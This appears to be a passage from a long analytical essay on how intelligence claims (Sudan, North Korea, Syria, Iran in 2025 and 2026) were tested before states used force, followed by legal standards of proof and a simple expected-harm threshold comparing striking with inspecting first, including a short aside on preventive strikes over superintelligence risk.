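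No outside body checked the claim before the strike or after it. Analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau, the office that later dissented on Iraq's aluminum tubes, doubted the evidence. Sudan asked the Security Council to send a team to examine the ruins, but the United States opposed the request. The owner hired an American chemist, whose samples from the site contained no EMPTA. The US government froze the owner's money but released it in 1999 after he sued.

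Clinton and his advisers stood by their decision. The 9/11 Commission noted in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's view. The claim has been neither proved nor disproved, though the innocent explanation looks more likely. Testing a second sample and using a second laboratory would have cost little, and the factory, in a capital city, would have stayed in place in the meantime.

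### The tunnels in North Korea

That same month, the press reported that US agencies had found an enormous excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, about 40 km from the country's main nuclear centre. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its production of plutonium, the other material used in nuclear bombs. The agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor there, or a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Their satellite pictures showed the digging and a tunnel entrance, but not what the tunnel was for.

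North Korea at first demanded $300 million for access. In March 1999, after months of talks and around the time the United States promised more food aid, it agreed to let Americans in. A State Department team visited in May and found a large, empty tunnel complex. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to extracting plutonium. A second team visited a year later and found nothing new.

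The visitors worked for the accuser, so this was not independent verification, meaning a check by a body that neither side controls. But their report was easy to believe because it went against their own government's suspicion. North Korea had nine months to remove equipment, though it could hardly have changed the shape of the tunnels.

The visit to Kumchang-ri cleared only that site. The Americans never learned what the tunnels were for, and by 2002 their agencies had concluded that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment elsewhere. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a working enrichment plant. Washington had avoided a false positive at Kumchang-ri, but taking the empty tunnels as proof of North Korea's honesty would have been a false negative.

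### The reactor in Syria

In the spring of 2007, Israel showed US officials photographs taken inside a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The building housed what looked like a copy of North Korea's plutonium reactor. US agencies checked the photographs against their own satellite pictures and other intelligence, and had high confidence that the building contained a reactor. They had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium or any work on a bomb.

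Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor. Bush refused, and later wrote that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies said it had a weapons program. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it under inspection, but Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007.

Syria denied that the destroyed building had been a reactor, cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. Washington did not tell the IAEA about the evidence until April 2008. IAEA inspectors visited the site once, that June, and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria did not let them return. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

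Bush's caution was a reasonable response to his experience in Iraq, but his agencies' low confidence reflected how little they had found, not how unlikely a weapons program was. The test that the CIA failed on the aluminum tubes gives a clearer answer. A state that wanted plutonium for bombs had a strong reason to build this kind of reactor in secret, without power lines, while a state that wanted electricity had little reason to. The missing extraction plant was a real gap in the evidence, but it did not make the civilian explanation plausible.

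Israel's strike also had milder consequences than many people feared. Syria did not retaliate, perhaps because Israel stayed silent and spared it the embarrassment. In 2014 the Islamic State group seized the area, which might have contained a reactor if Israel had not bombed it. Nobody knows whether Bush's plan would have worked. But bombing first made the facts harder to establish, and the IAEA took almost four years to conclude that the site was "very likely" a reactor.

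### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

Iran has long enriched uranium openly and says its purposes are peaceful, but it also ran a secret weapons program until 2003. After Donald Trump took the United States out of a deal that limited Iran's nuclear work, Iran enriched more uranium, and to higher levels. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% by June 2025, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, and most of the work of reaching that level is done by 60%. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kg of 60% uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

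The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb in "probably less than one week", The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran* reported. Building the weapon would take another few months, and US intelligence agencies did not think Iran had decided to build one. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Trump publicly called her assessment "wrong", and she then seemed to retreat from it, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*.

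Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. Within a day of the strikes, the DIA estimated with low confidence that they had delayed the program by less than six months, while the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said several facilities would take years to rebuild. Just Security pointed out that both could be right, because Iran might need years to rebuild all three sites but did not need all three to make a bomb. People familiar with the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agencies later settled on an estimate that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in four to eight months without rebuilding the sites.

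The White House called the DIA's leaked estimate "flat-out wrong." The FBI began looking for the leaker, and the administration said it would share less intelligence with Congress. Officials had some reason to object to the leak, but analysts would have learned from this response that the president did not welcome doubts about the raid.

### The claims made for war in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier for their third round of talks that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), Iran reportedly offered there to stop enriching for some years, accept broad inspections and accumulate no enriched uranium. It wanted to resume enrichment afterwards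 on a scale that Washington would not accept. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was "within our reach", and the two sides had arranged technical talks for the following week. Trump said on 27 February that he was "not happy" with how Iran was negotiating.

The association opposed the war and may be too hopeful about Iran's offer. An American official involved in the talks said Iran was not serious. But the technical talks were only days away, and the administration has not publicly identified any danger in waiting for them.

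Officials gave different reasons for attacking. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that Iran was building missiles and drones to shield its work on a bomb. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Israel was about to attack anyway, that Iran would then have hit American forces, and that it was safer to strike first. On 1 March the White House spoke of an "imminent nuclear threat", according to Watkins, in *US intelligence agencies 'not responsible'*. Three days later Trump went further, telling congressional leaders, "If we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've had a nuclear weapon" (Hall and Schneid, 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*).

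The table compares three of the claims with what the agencies had concluded.

| Subject | What Trump said | What US agencies had concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | Iran had "attempted to rebuild their nuclear program" | Iran had made no effort to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium |
| Time to a bomb | Two weeks | Four to eight months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one warhead |
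| Missiles able to reach the United States | "Soon" | By 2035, if Iran decided to pursue them |

Rubio's argument does not appear in the table because it did not depend on a weapons program. If Israel was certain to attack, he may well have been right about the danger to American forces. But that danger came from an ally's plans, which Washington could have tried to change.

In the first three days, American and Israeli aircraft carried out more than a thousand strikes but left Iran's main nuclear sites largely alone. Critics took this as proof that the nuclear threat was a pretext. A less cynical explanation is that the June raid had already wrecked what bombs could reach. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told members of Congress that the tunnels at Isfahan, which probably hold most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, were too deep for the largest American bomb. Under either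 explanation, the strikes were not stopping a bomb two weeks from completion.

### What the inspectors and the agencies thought

On 2 March, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in remarks released by the agency, "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" (IAEA, 2026). The next day, an interviewer asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb, and he said no. But in a post quoted in *IAEA says no evidence Iran is building a nuclear bomb* (Vakulyuk, 2026), he called the stockpile and Iran's refusal of full access "cause for serious concern".

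On 17 March Joe Kent resigned as head of the National Counterterrorism Center. He wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat" and that Israel and its American lobby had pushed the United States into the war. Kim (2026), in *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*, reports that Trump called Kent "weak on security" and said of officials who did not see Iran as a threat, "we don't want those people."

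Kent's letter deserves limited weight as evidence about uranium. He ran a counterterrorism office, and as Gabbard's chief of staff in 2025 he had pressed analysts to rewrite an assessment of a Venezuelan gang so it could not be used against her or Trump. But he was a Trump appointee who resigned over the issue, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who had strongly opposed his appointment, said he was right about the threat.

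Gabbard's testimony the next day was stronger evidence, because she was presenting the agencies' collective view. Her written statement said there had been "no efforts since then to try to rebuild their enrichment capability", and that Iran had buried the entrances to the bombed underground sites and sealed them with cement. She left this passage out when she spoke. According to the official text, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she told the senators that Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" and was keeping the IAEA out of key facilities.

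The written and spoken versions could both be true. Iran could clear rubble and stabilise damaged buildings without replacing any centrifuges, and the Arms Control Association saw signs of this work. But someone who heard only the spoken version would have thought the program was coming back. Warner accused Gabbard of leaving out the parts that contradicted the president, and she said that time had been running short. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* (2026), she later conceded that the written remarks reflected the agencies' assessment.

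The 2002 white paper also omitted the Iraq estimate's reassuring passages, and the public waited nine months for extracts from the estimate. This time senators had the full wording and could ask about it within hours, but that did them little good because the war was already in its third week.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the agencies had judged Iran's nuclear threat imminent. She replied that the president was "the only person who can determine" that. According to ABC News, she stood by the answer in the House the next day and would not say whether Iran had been weeks from a weapon.

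Her answer was partly right. A president has to decide whether a danger is close enough to justify force, and that decision involves more than intelligence. But how long Iran needed to produce a bomb is a factual question of the kind the agencies routinely answer. In 2002, they estimated that Iraq would need several years. Analysts can confirm or contradict a claim of two weeks, whatever "imminent" should mean in law.

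### The best case for the attack

The American and Israeli governments had good reason to be alarmed. Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which no civilian program needs. Grossi said that such enrichment was something "only countries with nuclear weapons have", according to Dawn's *Atomic agency head says no proof of Iran nuclear weapons programme* (2026). Iran had once run a weapons program and retained the knowledge from it. It had probably stored spare centrifuges away from the bombed sites, and some Israeli officials believed that it had small secret enrichment plants. It was also still working at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near its Natanz enrichment plant.

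The IAEA could also say little about what Iran was doing. Its inspectors left in July 2025, and Iran has kept them out of its most important sites since. By the time Mohamed ElBaradei said in March 2003 that he saw no revival of Iraq's nuclear program, his teams had carried out more than 200 inspections at sites they chose. Grossi said he saw no structured program in Iran, but his agency could not inspect the most important sites.

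Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official starts out 30% sure that Iran is secretly enriching. If inspectors would find such work 80% of the time and they find nothing, he should now be about 8% sure. If limited access means they would find it only 20% of the time, finding nothing should lower his estimate only to 26%. Satellites and spies partly made up for inspectors' limited access, and Gabbard's assessment relied on them too. But these methods are much better at watching a known tunnel entrance than at finding a small workshop nobody has noticed.

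The argument also depended on timing. Iran was making about 100 missiles a month, according to American officials, and could soon have been better able to retaliate against an attacker. Before the war, a former US intelligence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran's government was unusually weak after protests and economic collapse, and that "right now is the sweet spot". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he had attended all the briefings and that waiting would have meant mass American casualties. Ratcliffe called the intelligence provided before the attack "flawless" and said any fair-minded assessment would find that Iran posed a threat.

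This is a serious case for treating Iran as dangerous and demanding that it let the inspectors back in, but it does not support the two-week claim. The official who spoke of a sweet spot was describing a preventive war, which takes an opportunity to strike a weakened enemy, rather than a pre-emptive one, which responds to a need to strike before the enemy attacks. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Intelligence Committee and defended the war, called the threat "grave and growing", which also fits a preventive war much better.

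### What the war did to the evidence

The fighting has made it harder to find out what Iran has. IAEA inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, and they have never seen it. After three months of war in 2026, the IAEA's assessment had barely changed, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The agency was still asking Iran what had happened to the uranium.

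In June 2026, diplomacy briefly looked as if it might restore some of what had been lost. The United States bombed Iran on 10 June, and within about a week the two governments agreed on a preliminary deal. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and Washington would waive sanctions without ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Grossi said Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). He expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

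There is still no final agreement. On 13 November the IAEA told its member states that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The day before, Trump had said, "We don't need a deal with Iran," according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*.

Iran is responsible for shutting the inspectors out, and it had limited their access even before the attacks of June 2025. But a government under attack has a reason to hide the location of its remaining uranium from an agency whose findings its enemies will read. Iraq also feared in the 1990s that its enemies would learn what inspectors found. Iran's attackers now know less about the stockpile than they did before the attacks, and they can cite that uncertainty as a reason to attack again.

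Faulty intelligence also did harm during the war. Kim reports that outdated information probably led the United States to fire the missile that hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 165 people.

### Mistaken intelligence and disregarded intelligence

Bush and his officials exaggerated in 2002, but their own intelligence agencies agreed with the central claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. If the analysts had understood the tubes and checked who Curveball was, Bush would have had a much weaker document to show Congress. Reformers could therefore reasonably focus on getting analysts to test their sources and report their doubts.

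None of those reforms would have prevented the war of 2026, because Trump was free to ignore even a more careful assessment. The agencies had already concluded that Iran was not rebuilding its enrichment program and that it was months away from having the material for a bomb. Trump said otherwise, and he did not have to explain the difference before he attacked.

Trump and his supporters could answer that he had secret information contradicting the published view. Nobody outside the government can rule that out, and Israel certainly gave him its own intelligence. But American officials who had seen the classified assessments told The Philadelphia Inquirer that nothing in them showed sudden progress on missiles or nuclear work before the strikes. Gabbard, whom Trump had appointed, also had good reason to mention any supporting evidence she had.

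A president may sometimes be right to overrule his intelligence agencies. In 1990 they thought Iraq was years from a bomb, and a president who disbelieved them would have been closer to the truth. They may also have missed something in Iran, and no one can rule that out until inspectors have accounted for the uranium, so it is too early to call Iran a second false positive. But a president who overrules his agencies should still say so and give his reasons, and Trump instead presented his own estimate as a known fact.

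The two kinds of failure also overlap. In 2002 Bush relied on a wrong assessment of Iraq's weapons, but his officials also went well beyond their intelligence on its links with al-Qaeda, and many people believe he would have gone to war whatever the agencies wrote. In Syria he later let his agencies' doubts stop him, but their assessment was too cautious, since the reactor was real. Good analysis helps only if a leader is willing to be restrained by it, and even then it may restrain him when the threat is real.

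### The chemical weapons claims of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Israeli officials told Washington that Iran was rapidly developing ways to put chemical weapons on missiles or smuggle them abroad, and that this was more urgent than the nuclear danger. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran may use chemical weapons, Israel warns US, but officials doubt intelligence* summarised a New York Times report on the American reaction. Some senior American officials were worried, while others thought Israel's government was trying to restart full-scale war, and a few were reminded of Iraq in 2002.

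According to that report, American intelligence officers largely agree that Iran is developing chemical weapons but disagree about whether its leaders would use them, especially if nobody attacks Iran again. This matters because an attack meant to prevent their use might provoke it. US agencies made a similar judgement about Saddam in 2002, but the public white paper left it out.

Ravid (2026), in *Trump weighs strikes on Iran as Israel warns of chemical weapons*, adds that Israel says it has intelligence that Iran has increased its research and conducted tests. American and Israeli officials told him that Iran had stepped up its work but could not yet carry out a chemical attack. Roman Gofman, the head of Israel's Mossad spy agency, argued in Washington that waiting would only mean fighting later under worse conditions. One senior American official felt the warning was "driven by an agenda".

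An accuser's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Israel wanted action against the Syrian reactor too, and its photographs were genuine. The cases differ so far in what others have been able to examine. In 2007 Israel gave the Americans pictures that they could compare with their own. A regional official said that in 2026 it gave Gulf governments its conclusions without the supporting evidence, and that they did not take the claims seriously.

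The Israeli warnings that Ravid described concerned chemical weapons, but on 18 November Trump added biological weapons, telling Fox News that Iran was "looking at gases, looking at bio, because we've shut them out with the nuclear". Open Magazine's *Is Iran the New Iraq?* reported that Iran's foreign ministry denied everything and recalled Colin Powell holding up a vial at the Security Council in 2003. A guilty government would issue the same denial, and Powell's errors about Iraq are not evidence of what Iran is doing in its laboratories.

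The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a way to check, because Iran is a member and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The United States could request one, but Israel could not because it never ratified the treaty. Inspectors would have trouble working in a country at war, and a small laboratory is easy to clean before they arrive. But a refusal or an obstructed visit would give other governments information that Israel's briefings have not, and incriminating evidence from the site would persuade many of the doubters.

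The war continues at a lower level. Iran has been attacking ships and sending drones at American bases in the Gulf, and the United States has carried out unannounced strikes. *'We've Got Time'* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that Trump said in November he was in no hurry to make major decisions about renewed fighting before January. By 5 December he was still considering large-scale strikes and had given no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says U.S. Could Act Soon or Wait on Renewed Iran Strikes* (2026).

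## How sure should a state be before it coerces another?

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter sets no standard for how close an attack must be or how good the evidence for it must be, so American officials could argue in 2026 about whether Iran's threat was imminent.

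The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell applied these rules to Iraq in *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense* (2002), seven months before the invasion. She accepted that a state need not wait until it has been hit, but thought the attack must already be under way. On her view, the United States could lawfully have attacked the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor if it had clear and convincing intelligence that the fleet had orders to attack. Lawyers often cite a formula that American and British officials agreed on in 1842, after a British raid on the American steamboat *Caroline*, which says the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

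A weapon that a state might use one day does not meet this test. O'Connell argued that neither possessing weapons of mass destruction nor breaking a UN disarmament order is an armed attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Even the American ambassador said Israel had violated the Charter, in particular because it had not first exhausted peaceful alternatives. The head of the IAEA testified that his agency had found no unlawful weapons work in Iraq, though that assurance looks weaker now, given what the agency missed there over the next ten years.

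The law therefore treats what a state must prove separately from how strong the proof must be. If O'Connell is right, self-defence would not have justified the invasion even if the American agencies had been correct about every Iraqi weapon. The United States and Britain mainly argued that earlier Security Council resolutions authorised the invasion, but most international lawyers rejected that argument.

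Requiring that an attack be imminent also makes the evidence easier to check. George Perkovich wrote in *Truth or Dare* (2004) that "an imminent threat is one that can be seen". Other governments can observe a fleet at sea or an army on a border more easily than a program hidden in ordinary factories. Perkovich doubted whether intelligence about such a program could ever be certain enough to justify an attack. He wanted governments to negotiate guidelines for these cases, but they have not agreed on any. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, the law on when a state may act is still changing, particularly for terrorist groups and weapons of mass destruction.

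### The oil platforms

In 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. Iran sued under its 1955 treaty with the United States, which argued that it had acted to protect its security and in self-defence. The International Court of Justice (2003) ruled on the case eight months after the invasion of Iraq.

The first American attack followed a missile strike on the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile. The United States offered satellite pictures of launch sites on Iranian-held territory, but the judges did not find them clear enough. A Kuwaiti officer testified that he had seen the missile pass overhead. But he gave his statement ten years later, had seen neither the launch nor the impact, and had signed an Arabic version that left out the missile's direction.

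The United States also pointed out that Lloyd's, Jane's and other respected publications had blamed Iran. The Court replied that it did not know where they had got their information, and that widespread reports may turn out "to derive from a single source". American analysts had made this mistake a year earlier, when they gave weight to the number of reports that came from one source, Curveball.

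The United States had the burden of proof and its evidence was insufficient, so the judges ruled against it on this point without having to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to be responsible.

The United States had better evidence for the second attack. In April 1988 a mine damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors. Searchers found other mines moored in the same area, with serial numbers matching those of mines found on an Iranian ship that Americans had boarded the year before. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time.

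The United States had asked for "a measure of discretion" in judging what its security required. The Court refused, at least for self-defence, where it said the test of necessity was "strict and objective". It noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms. This did not suggest that the United States saw attacking them as necessary. A government that has never asked its target to stop will find it hard to argue that only force would work. The Court also, however, rejected Iran's claim that the attacks had violated the treaty's guarantee of free commerce.

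### Clear and convincing evidence

The Court never said how strong the American evidence needed to be. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003), Rosalyn Higgins, one of its judges, objected that without a stated standard nobody could know why the evidence about the mine had failed. She thought that evidence was "on any test rather weighty". The Court had discussed the missile in fifteen paragraphs and the mine in only one.

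James Green's *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* distinguishes four standards of proof that international courts have used. Prima facie evidence merely points towards a claim. A preponderance of evidence makes the claim more likely than not, and clear and convincing evidence makes it substantially more likely than not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt makes it virtually indisputable.

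Green infers that the judges in the platforms case required clear and convincing evidence, because they rejected evidence pointing to Iran without requiring near certainty. He thinks this is the right standard because a bare balance of probabilities is too weak a basis for starting a war, and a state that really is under attack cannot be expected to remove every reasonable doubt before it responds. But in a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the Court seemed to require convincing evidence of some attacks and to accept less for others. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) also finds the Court's approach highly flexible.

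O'Connell argues that governments already accept the clear and convincing standard when they explain themselves in public. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States waited almost four weeks before bombing Afghanistan, and showed its NATO allies evidence that they called "compelling". Green cites her finding that American officials also claimed to have compelling or convincing evidence when the United States bombed Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998.

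The Sudanese example weakens her argument as much as it supports it. The United States relied on the soil sample from Al-Shifa and was also the only judge of whether it was convincing. A standard of evidence restrains a government much less if nobody else applies it, so the procedure for applying the standard matters as well as its wording.

### Waxman's reasonableness test

Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had worked on security policy in the US government, thought that demands for near certainty would fail in the cases that matter most. Waxman (2012), in *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, compared Adlai Stevenson's 1962 presentation to the Security Council on behalf of the United States with Colin Powell's in 2003. Stevenson showed photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba that nobody could plausibly dispute, while Powell offered a set of circumstantial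 clues, which is the kind of evidence Waxman expected in future cases.

In *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, Waxman (2009) argues that a state may act without the Security Council in a narrow set of cases, if force is reasonably necessary by an objective standard. He rejects both the traditional view, that only the Council can authorise force unless a threat is imminent and specific, and the rival view that each state may decide for itself. He also thinks that the Council's procedures and his test could reinforce each other.

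Waxman thought that, besides evidence of weapons, the accuser would need evidence that the other side meant to use them or to rely on them for protection while doing something else hostile. A reasonable official could have believed in late 2002 that Saddam had chemical weapons, but the American intelligence agencies' own view of his intentions made the case for necessity weak.

The word "reasonable" still leaves largely open how sure a state must be. Waxman acknowledged that rules of evidence reflect choices about which risks to accept. Two officials can agree that the chance of a hidden weapon is 20% and disagree about whether to strike, because one is thinking about the damage from the weapon and the other about the damage from the war.

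### A simple threshold

Some simple algebra clarifies that disagreement. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *H* the harm it would do if nobody acted. Acting causes a loss *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a fraction *e* of the harm if it is.

A state that does nothing can expect to lose *pH*. A state that acts pays *C* and can still expect to lose the part of the harm it fails to prevent, which is *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. Acting is therefore better when *C* is less than *peH*, or in other words when

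*p* > *C* / (*eH*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would do 100 units of harm and prevent half of the 1,000 units that the suspected project would otherwise cause. The threshold is 100 divided by 500, or 20%. If the project would cause 100,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

Condoleezza Rice used this logic in the most famous line of the campaign for war. On 8 September 2002, in the television interview in which she discussed the tubes, she said, "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." Proof of a nuclear weapon may arrive only when it explodes, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Similarly, it is rational to insure a house against a fire that will probably never happen.

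Bush's National Security Strategy of that month said that the United States "cannot remain idle while dangers gather". According to Brookings (2016), the strategy's apparent claim to a right to use force preventively underpinned the decision to invade Iraq six months later. *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (Posner and Sykes, 2004) defended part of this reasoning. It used a formal model of when states should use force against "rogue" states, and concluded that the law might properly allow them to act before a threat is imminent under certain conditions.

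In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported how Vice President Dick Cheney reacted in November 2001 to news that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that they were helping it get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

The formula does not support him. A 1% chance should count as 1%, however bad the outcome. If the harm is 1,000, a strike at 1% would prevent an expected harm of 5, well below the 100 needed to justify it. Treating the 1% as a certainty raises that 5 to 500, which is a hundred times too high. If the harm is 100,000, a strike would pass the test at 1%, but only because the harm is so large.

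People who fear superintelligence can put a much larger harm into the formula. If the harm is 10 million in the units used above, the threshold is one chance in 50,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce an international ban on large AI training runs.

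No intelligence agency can tell a danger of one in 50,000 (0.002%) from a danger of one in 500. An error of one percentage point rarely changes the decision when the threshold for coercion is 20%, but it determines the decision when the threshold is 0.002%, and almost any hostile state with a large data centre would then qualify as a target. The reasoning for such a low threshold is valid if its inputs are right, but the evidence no longer affects the decision.

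### When acting causes the catastrophe

The calculation so far has assumed that the harm from a strike is fixed at 100. But a strike can start a larger war, and if the target has nuclear weapons, that war could be as bad as the danger the strike was meant to prevent.

Suppose a strike meant to avert a harm of 100,000 has a 1% chance of causing an equally large one. The strike's expected harm rises from 100 to 1,100, and the threshold for striking rises from 0.2% to 2.2%. Raising the stakes further no longer pushes the threshold toward zero, because a larger catastrophe also increases the strike's expected harm. If the strike is half effective, the threshold cannot fall below 2%, even when the catastrophe is human extinction.

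An attack can also set off the danger it is meant to prevent. The Carnegie Endowment noted that US intelligence thought Saddam was likely to arm terrorists only if an invasion made him desperate. In such a case *e* may be zero or negative, and then no probability is high enough to justify acting.

Jessica Stern, a terrorism scholar, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, criticised the Bush administration's strategy in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006). They saw it as a version of the precautionary principle, which in environmental policy means acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Like strict versions of the principle, the strategy moved the burden of proof on to the suspect. The administration disliked the principle when others applied it to the environment. Stern and Wiener did not oppose precaution, but they wanted governments to analyse the new risks that any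 precaution creates, including war, as regulators do with a drug's possible side effects.

### The innocent targets

A low threshold also means hitting many states that have done nothing. If a government strikes whenever the probability of guilt is just above 20%, and its estimates are accurate, about four out of five of its targets will be innocent. If it strikes at 0.2%, about 499 out of 500 will be innocent.

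The formula accounts for these mistakes only if *C* includes everyone's losses. A government is likely to count its own soldiers and budget first. In Iraq most of the dead were Iraqis and Syrians, and their deaths would hardly appear in a calculation that covered only American losses.

A government that considers only the harm a single attack would do overlooks what could happen if other states followed the same rule. In *Preventive War*, first published in 2004, the philosopher David Luban (2016) judged the doctrine of preventive war by what would happen if states generally adopted it. He concluded that a general permission to attack threats before they mature would make wars too frequent. Two rivals who both accept the doctrine each have a reason to strike first, because each knows the other may strike on a suspicion.

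Luban still allowed a restricted version against serious threats from rogue states, by which he meant militaristic states with a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing capacity to do harm. Henry Shue (2005), a philosopher who doubted that such attacks made the United States safer, read the essay as largely a defence of Bush's policy. That seems harsh, since Luban rejected the general doctrine, but his restriction would have done little to protect Iraq. Iraq under Saddam met most of the description, and to judge whether its capacity to do harm was growing, a government would have had to rely on the intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

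Luban also excluded threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions, because including them would justify too many wars. That makes his rule awkward to apply to AI. A state building superintelligence to dominate its rivals might qualify as a target, but a state that might carelessly lose control of what it built apparently would not, even though its carelessness could also kill people. The distinction makes some sense, because a careless government does not want the disaster either, and good evidence of the danger may persuade it to stop.

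### Inspecting first

Governments usually have more choices than striking or doing nothing. In March 2003, the main alternative to invasion was to let the inspectors continue. The threshold formula leaves out this choice, so a strike can meet the threshold even when another option would be better.

With the first set of numbers and a 30% probability that the danger is real, striking now prevents an expected 150 of harm at a loss of 100, for an expected net gain of 50. If a perfect inspection is available and its only drawback is a delay that reduces the harm prevented by 10%, the state can inspect first and strike only if the danger is real. That strike would prevent 450 of harm at a loss of 100, for a net gain of 350. A 30% chance of that gain is worth 105, more than twice the value of striking at once.

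Inspections can miss real dangers or report ones that don't exist, so the table also includes inspections that make these errors. It assumes that the state strikes only if the inspectors report a danger.

| Choice, at a 30% probability | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.3 × 500 − 100 | 50 |
| Perfect inspection | 0.3 × 350 | 105 |
| Inspection that finds 60% of real dangers | 0.3 × 0.6 × 350 | 63 |
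| The same, but it also wrongly accuses 10% of innocent states | 63 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 | 56 |
| Inspection that finds 40% of real dangers | 0.3 × 0.4 × 350 | 42 |

If inspectors never make false accusations, they need to find a real danger only about 48% of the time for inspecting first to be better than striking now. But an inspection that would rarely find a real danger only uses up time, and this may be the case when the target keeps inspectors away from the important sites. An inspection is also worthless if the government would attack regardless of what the inspectors found, which may have been the position in Washington by March 2003.

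Delay matters more as the stakes rise. A perfect inspection avoids the harm of striking innocent states, which is (1 − *p*)*C*, but the delay can forfeit part of the benefit, which totals *peH*. In the example, inspecting avoids a harm of 70 and puts a benefit of 150 at risk, so it is better unless the delay forfeits more than about 47% of the benefit.

If the harm is 100,000 instead, a 30% probability puts 15,000 at risk, and inspecting first is worse once the delay loses 0.5% of that. This is the best argument for striking quickly, and it is a good one if the danger is enormous, fairly likely, and becoming impossible to stop. At a 1% probability, inspecting first saves 99 and puts 500 at risk, so it remains better until the delay loses about 20% of the 500. The one-percent doctrine therefore supports sending inspectors quickly much more than it supports bombing.

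The case for inspection is also stronger if the strike itself could cause a catastrophe. With the 1% risk used earlier, a state facing a 30% probability and a harm of 100,000 could lose about 5% of the benefit, ten times as much as before, and inspection would still be worthwhile.

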